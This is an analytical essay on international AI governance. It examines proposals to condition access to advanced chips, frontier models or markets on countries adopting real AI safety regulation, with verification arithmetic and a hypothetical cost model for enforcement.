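*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international agreement that builds on the American lead in AI and US allies' control of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits, which could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash, are meant to compensate countries for the cost of regulating. The supplier clubs for missiles and nuclear goods never offered such compensation systematically.

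International staff would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. An expelled country would lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe expects that the arrangement would at first look like a new CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. States without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips, which make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield would build up to this in stages:

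1. Chip companies give each advanced chip an identity number and report transfers to a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it passes on, and auditors check the registry at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
4. Suppliers refuse chips to countries outside the agreement.

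Malaysia lacked even the registry in December 2026, when it had to ask Washington who was importing its chips.

Later proposals change what countries are offered or what they must do to get it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would give countries access to chips if they can test models and audit the chips' usage records. It notes that American export policy already sets conditions, such as letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for using market access instead, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a dangerous system. Under its plan, a coalition of democracies would bar uncertified AI services from its markets.

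Two other plans would have countries stop frontier AI development rather than regulate it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict frontier development, with chip controls and sanctions against states that stay out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China sign first and then press others to join. Finke also notes that under most such plans the limits are temporary. A government would have less reason to build a good permanent regulator for a temporary agreement.

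For any of these bargains to produce working regulators, five premises have to hold:

1. A few suppliers hold something that other countries need.
2. They will withhold it even from friends.
3. Somebody has defined the standard.
4. Suppliers can tell real adoption from paper adoption.
5. No rival offers the same thing without the condition.

### Is the supply concentrated?

Conditional access to AI hardware could spread safety standards because few companies supply it. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. The companies at these steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot stockpile them and must keep returning to the supplier.

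China has not caught up in AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

But countries need this hardware in bulk only if they want to train large models or host a big data centre. Trager and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes far less computing than building one. A government that just wants good AI in its hospitals and tax office can get it with a modest number of chips, or by paying a foreign provider.

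### Would suppliers withhold it from friends?

The record on chips suggests that conditional access would not spread AI safety standards. The Diffusion Rule, which the United States never enforced, capped sales to several NATO members. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, objected that controls should constrain adversaries, not allies such as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defended a tiered system, but wanted the United States to treat India, Israel and Poland better and use chips to strike deals with undecided states. If friendly countries can expect chips anyway, conditional access gives them no reason to change their laws.

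The other access conditions that have been proposed or agreed do not require a regulator who can stop a dangerous model. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended data centre partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that would keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing. The actual deals concerned security, diversion and investment.

Belfield expects suppliers to become stricter once they regulate AI themselves, because an unregulated "compute haven" would undercut their own companies. That is plausible, but the United States would have to regulate first. Schwab and colleagues quote AI policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks Washington treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative, so international rules cannot bind it.

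Aviation offers better evidence that a supplier can be strict with friendly countries. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which barred Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had amended its aviation law. Mexico was one of America's closest trading partners, but the penalty was narrow, a technical agency made the decision, and both sides knew the standard. A ban on all advanced chips would be much broader, and presidents have made decisions about chip sales themselves.

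### Has anyone defined the standard?

The missile regime could set its threshold at a fixed range and payload. AI safety has few comparable thresholds, and the available ones differ. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of a licensing threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would need a licence under the first threshold but fall below the other two.

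Testing is the least settled part. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions that call for safety testing, and most did not specify a benchmark or what would count as failing. Only two provisions in the sample addressed how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which is the natural question to ask about biological weapons. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and has no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. It is hard to ask a country to enforce a test that the best-equipped evaluators do not trust.

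The other three elements are easier to write down. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders. An incident rule needs a definition of an incident and a deadline. Whether a regulator may block a release can be determined from the law. Suppliers could therefore start with these three and add tests as testing matures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests accrediting private evaluators to assess models alongside government safety institutes, which would also give small countries evaluators they could hire.

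### Could outsiders spot a fake?

How well inspectors can verify compliance depends on what they are checking. Chips can be counted. Suppose a country reports 100,000 chips but has secretly let 1,000 go abroad. If nobody can fake a chip, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one missing. Asking for 100 chips would still give a 63 percent chance. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs a great many chips.

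Checking how the chips are used is harder. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals rely on tools that are not yet ready for government use, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

Judging a regulator is harder still. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, checks whether a country achieves eleven outcomes as well as whether it has the right laws. Trager and colleagues would copy this method. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies a similar idea to rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A country with suitable policies can reach the third of five grades, but the top two also require regulatory action. This is better than counting laws, though a single token case might satisfy the requirement.

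Most applicant countries would have no enforcement cases. A country without a frontier developer will never receive an application to release a frontier model, so its regulator can't refuse one, just as a country that ships few listed goods may have nobody to prosecute. Inspectors would learn more there from how officials treat data centres, for instance whether they have ever fined one for a late report or made it drop a customer.

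### Does a rival offer the same without conditions?

Huawei can supply some of the hardware. TechNode (December 2026) reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. However, serving a model to users is easier than training one, and China needs most of its limited chip output at home. The value of the best alternative, *A*, is still low for a country that wants to train a frontier model.

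Finished American models have close substitutes. Chinese companies publish capable models with downloadable weights that trail the best American ones by some months. A report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which The Record covered in November 2026, says that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta can adopt them too, without promising anything to Washington.

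The fifth premise therefore holds for countries that want to build or host AI on a large scale, but not for the much larger number that only want to use it. This limits what conditional access could achieve, but it could still influence the countries whose data centres matter most for the safety of frontier training.

### Chips, models and markets

Chips are the prize in most of the proposals, but suppliers could also offer access to the strongest models or to a large market.

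| Prize | Who can withhold it | Who has to change | What a cheat keeps | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Exporting governments | Companies or governments | Chips already delivered | Huawei chips, or rented chips abroad |
| Strongest models | The developers | The organisation using them | Past output only | Chinese open-weight models |
| EU market | EU and national authorities | Companies that sell there | Sales elsewhere | Other markets |

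Developers already set conditions on access to models. Anthropic offers two versions of the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos without their governments having to change anything.

A group of governments could try to make this a condition on states by asking developers to offer the unrestricted versions only where a competent regulator exists. One big advantage of model access as a reward is that the supplier can end it almost immediately. O'Keefe worries that a country might join the agreement, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. A country could not leave with a service that runs on someone else's computers. But developers compete for customers, and a hospital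 would reasonably object to losing a useful tool because its parliament has not passed a law.

### The EU AI Act abroad

The EU is the only large market that makes model developers test their most capable models as a condition of selling there. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and an EU office can fine companies that don't comply. The requirement applies to companies wherever they are based. Unlike an adequacy decision for personal data, the Act offers nothing to a foreign government that copies it.

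In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast the influence of the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. They expected some companies to sell EU-compliant products worldwide, especially medical devices and software for managing workers. They also expected other governments to borrow from the text, above all its rules for "high-risk" uses, mainly because the EU had a ready-made model and influence in standards bodies. They thought the EU was unlikely to make access conditional on equivalent foreign laws, since the draft had no adequacy-style clause.

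Four years later, the forecast looks right about what would spread and too hopeful about how much of it would become law.

- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the European model. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses and makes developers of the very largest systems assess and reduce risks. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.
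- Japan passed an act in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. It puts testing requirements on companies that sell generative AI to the government. One Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as an order, so weak law may understate the real pressure.
- Brazil's Senate approved a bill with European features in December 2024, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026.
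- Chile's government wrote a text closely modelled on the EU's. Two Chilean experts expected it to go no further, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.
- Kenya and Nigeria have drafted demanding duties for AI providers and have not passed them.

Governments borrowing from the EU AI Act have mostly taken its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. The Act's testing duty falls under a separate category, general-purpose models, which Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction had adopted by name. The part of the Act that matters most for frontier safety has therefore hardly spread through foreign law.

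Safety standards may still spread through products. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra European paperwork only for European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be too expensive. If the second argument is right, a user in Brazil gets a model that has passed European tests, but Brazil still has no regulator who could reject a later model.

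### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on common safeguards directly. It takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
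- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list covers testing and incident reporting but does not explicitly require a regulator who can refuse. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The proposal sets no conditions on access, so a country that stays out would lose nothing that Britain now provides. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise without requiring them to adopt anything. Like American export control training, this help could make enforcement easier without giving a government a reason to enforce.

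Britain has little to withhold, since it does not make the advanced chips. The G20 also works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, which would be hard to combine with making threats. Britain also plans to seek the international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, its institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes. Other governments could sign the agreement and point out that they had done as much as Britain.

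### An invented state that wants a data centre

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has cheap hydropower and no AI developers. A local company wants to build a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. The suppliers agree to sell the chips if the country licenses the centre, keeps a register of chips, reports customers who train large models and gives a regulator the power to cut those customers off.

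All the figures are invented. The centre is worth $4 billion to the country over ten years (*B*). The country could instead use whatever Chinese chips it can get to build a smaller centre worth $2.5 billion (*A*). Passing the law costs $10 million (*c*). Enforcing it costs $600 million (*k*), of which $400 million pays for the regulator and the rest is lost business from customers turned away.

Earlier versions of the calculation treated rivals and changing rules separately. When both are included, the government does better to enforce the law than to adopt it only on paper if *qp*(*B* − *A*) > *k*, where *q* is the chance that the rule lasts and *p* is the chance that the supplier catches and punishes cheating. Here *qp* must exceed 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 0.4. Enforcement is the better choice if *p* and *q* are both 0.7, which makes their product 0.49, but not if both are 0.6, which makes it 0.36.

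Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

| Situation | *B* − *A* ($bn) | Net cost of enforcing ($bn) | *qp* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| The rival's centre is worth $3.2 billion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| No rival at all | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Shared inspectors halve the cost | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| The country gains $0.2 billion in security | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

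Sharing inspectors helps almost as much here as removing every rival, and is much easier to arrange. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies directly for any state that wants this.

The calculation also assumes that a recipient loses the centre if it cheats. But if the suppliers ship all 100,000 chips at once, a recipient that cheats keeps most of the value until the chips are out of date. The suppliers would do better to ship the chips in yearly batches, much as the United States granted section 5(k) benefits in stages in the 1980s.

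Most real governments can currently buy advanced chips without promising anything about AI safety. This makes *A* equal to *B*, so no value of *p* or *q* is high enough.

### Driving states to rivals, and entrenching one country

Critics can reply that conditions push countries towards China. Countries have turned to other suppliers before. France fuelled India's Tarapur power station when the United States would not, and China built Pakistan's reactors. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions and concludes that the shared benefits must be generous. Belfield answers that existing export controls already encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, so a safety agreement would add little to the temptation. That was a fair reply in 2024, but a safety condition would create a new temptation for the many countries that can now buy freely.

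The objection is strongest when the conditions apply to a finished model, because the Chinese alternative is free and good. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. A country pushed towards a downloaded model also gets a system that its developer cannot monitor or withdraw. Conditions make more sense for very large orders of chips, which Huawei would struggle to replace.

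The other worry is that safety conditions would lock in American dominance. Belfield compares it to the complaint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. CNAS gave the worry some substance by recommending safeguards meant to keep Gulf states behind the United States in computing. Conditions with that aim would stay in place however well a state behaved.

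Supporters have suggested several remedies. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the organisation's board to countries without frontier AI. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the benefits package from the start, and wants procedures that restrain the most powerful members. Belfield adds that a certificate at least gives excluded countries a way in, unlike the chip controls on China.

These remedies work only if the strongest member accepts them. The UN aviation agency audits the United States as well as Mexico, so the FAA can hold other countries to a standard that outsiders also apply to the United States. An AI agreement on the same terms would let foreign auditors judge how the United States oversees its developers, but no American offer of chips has included such a provision.
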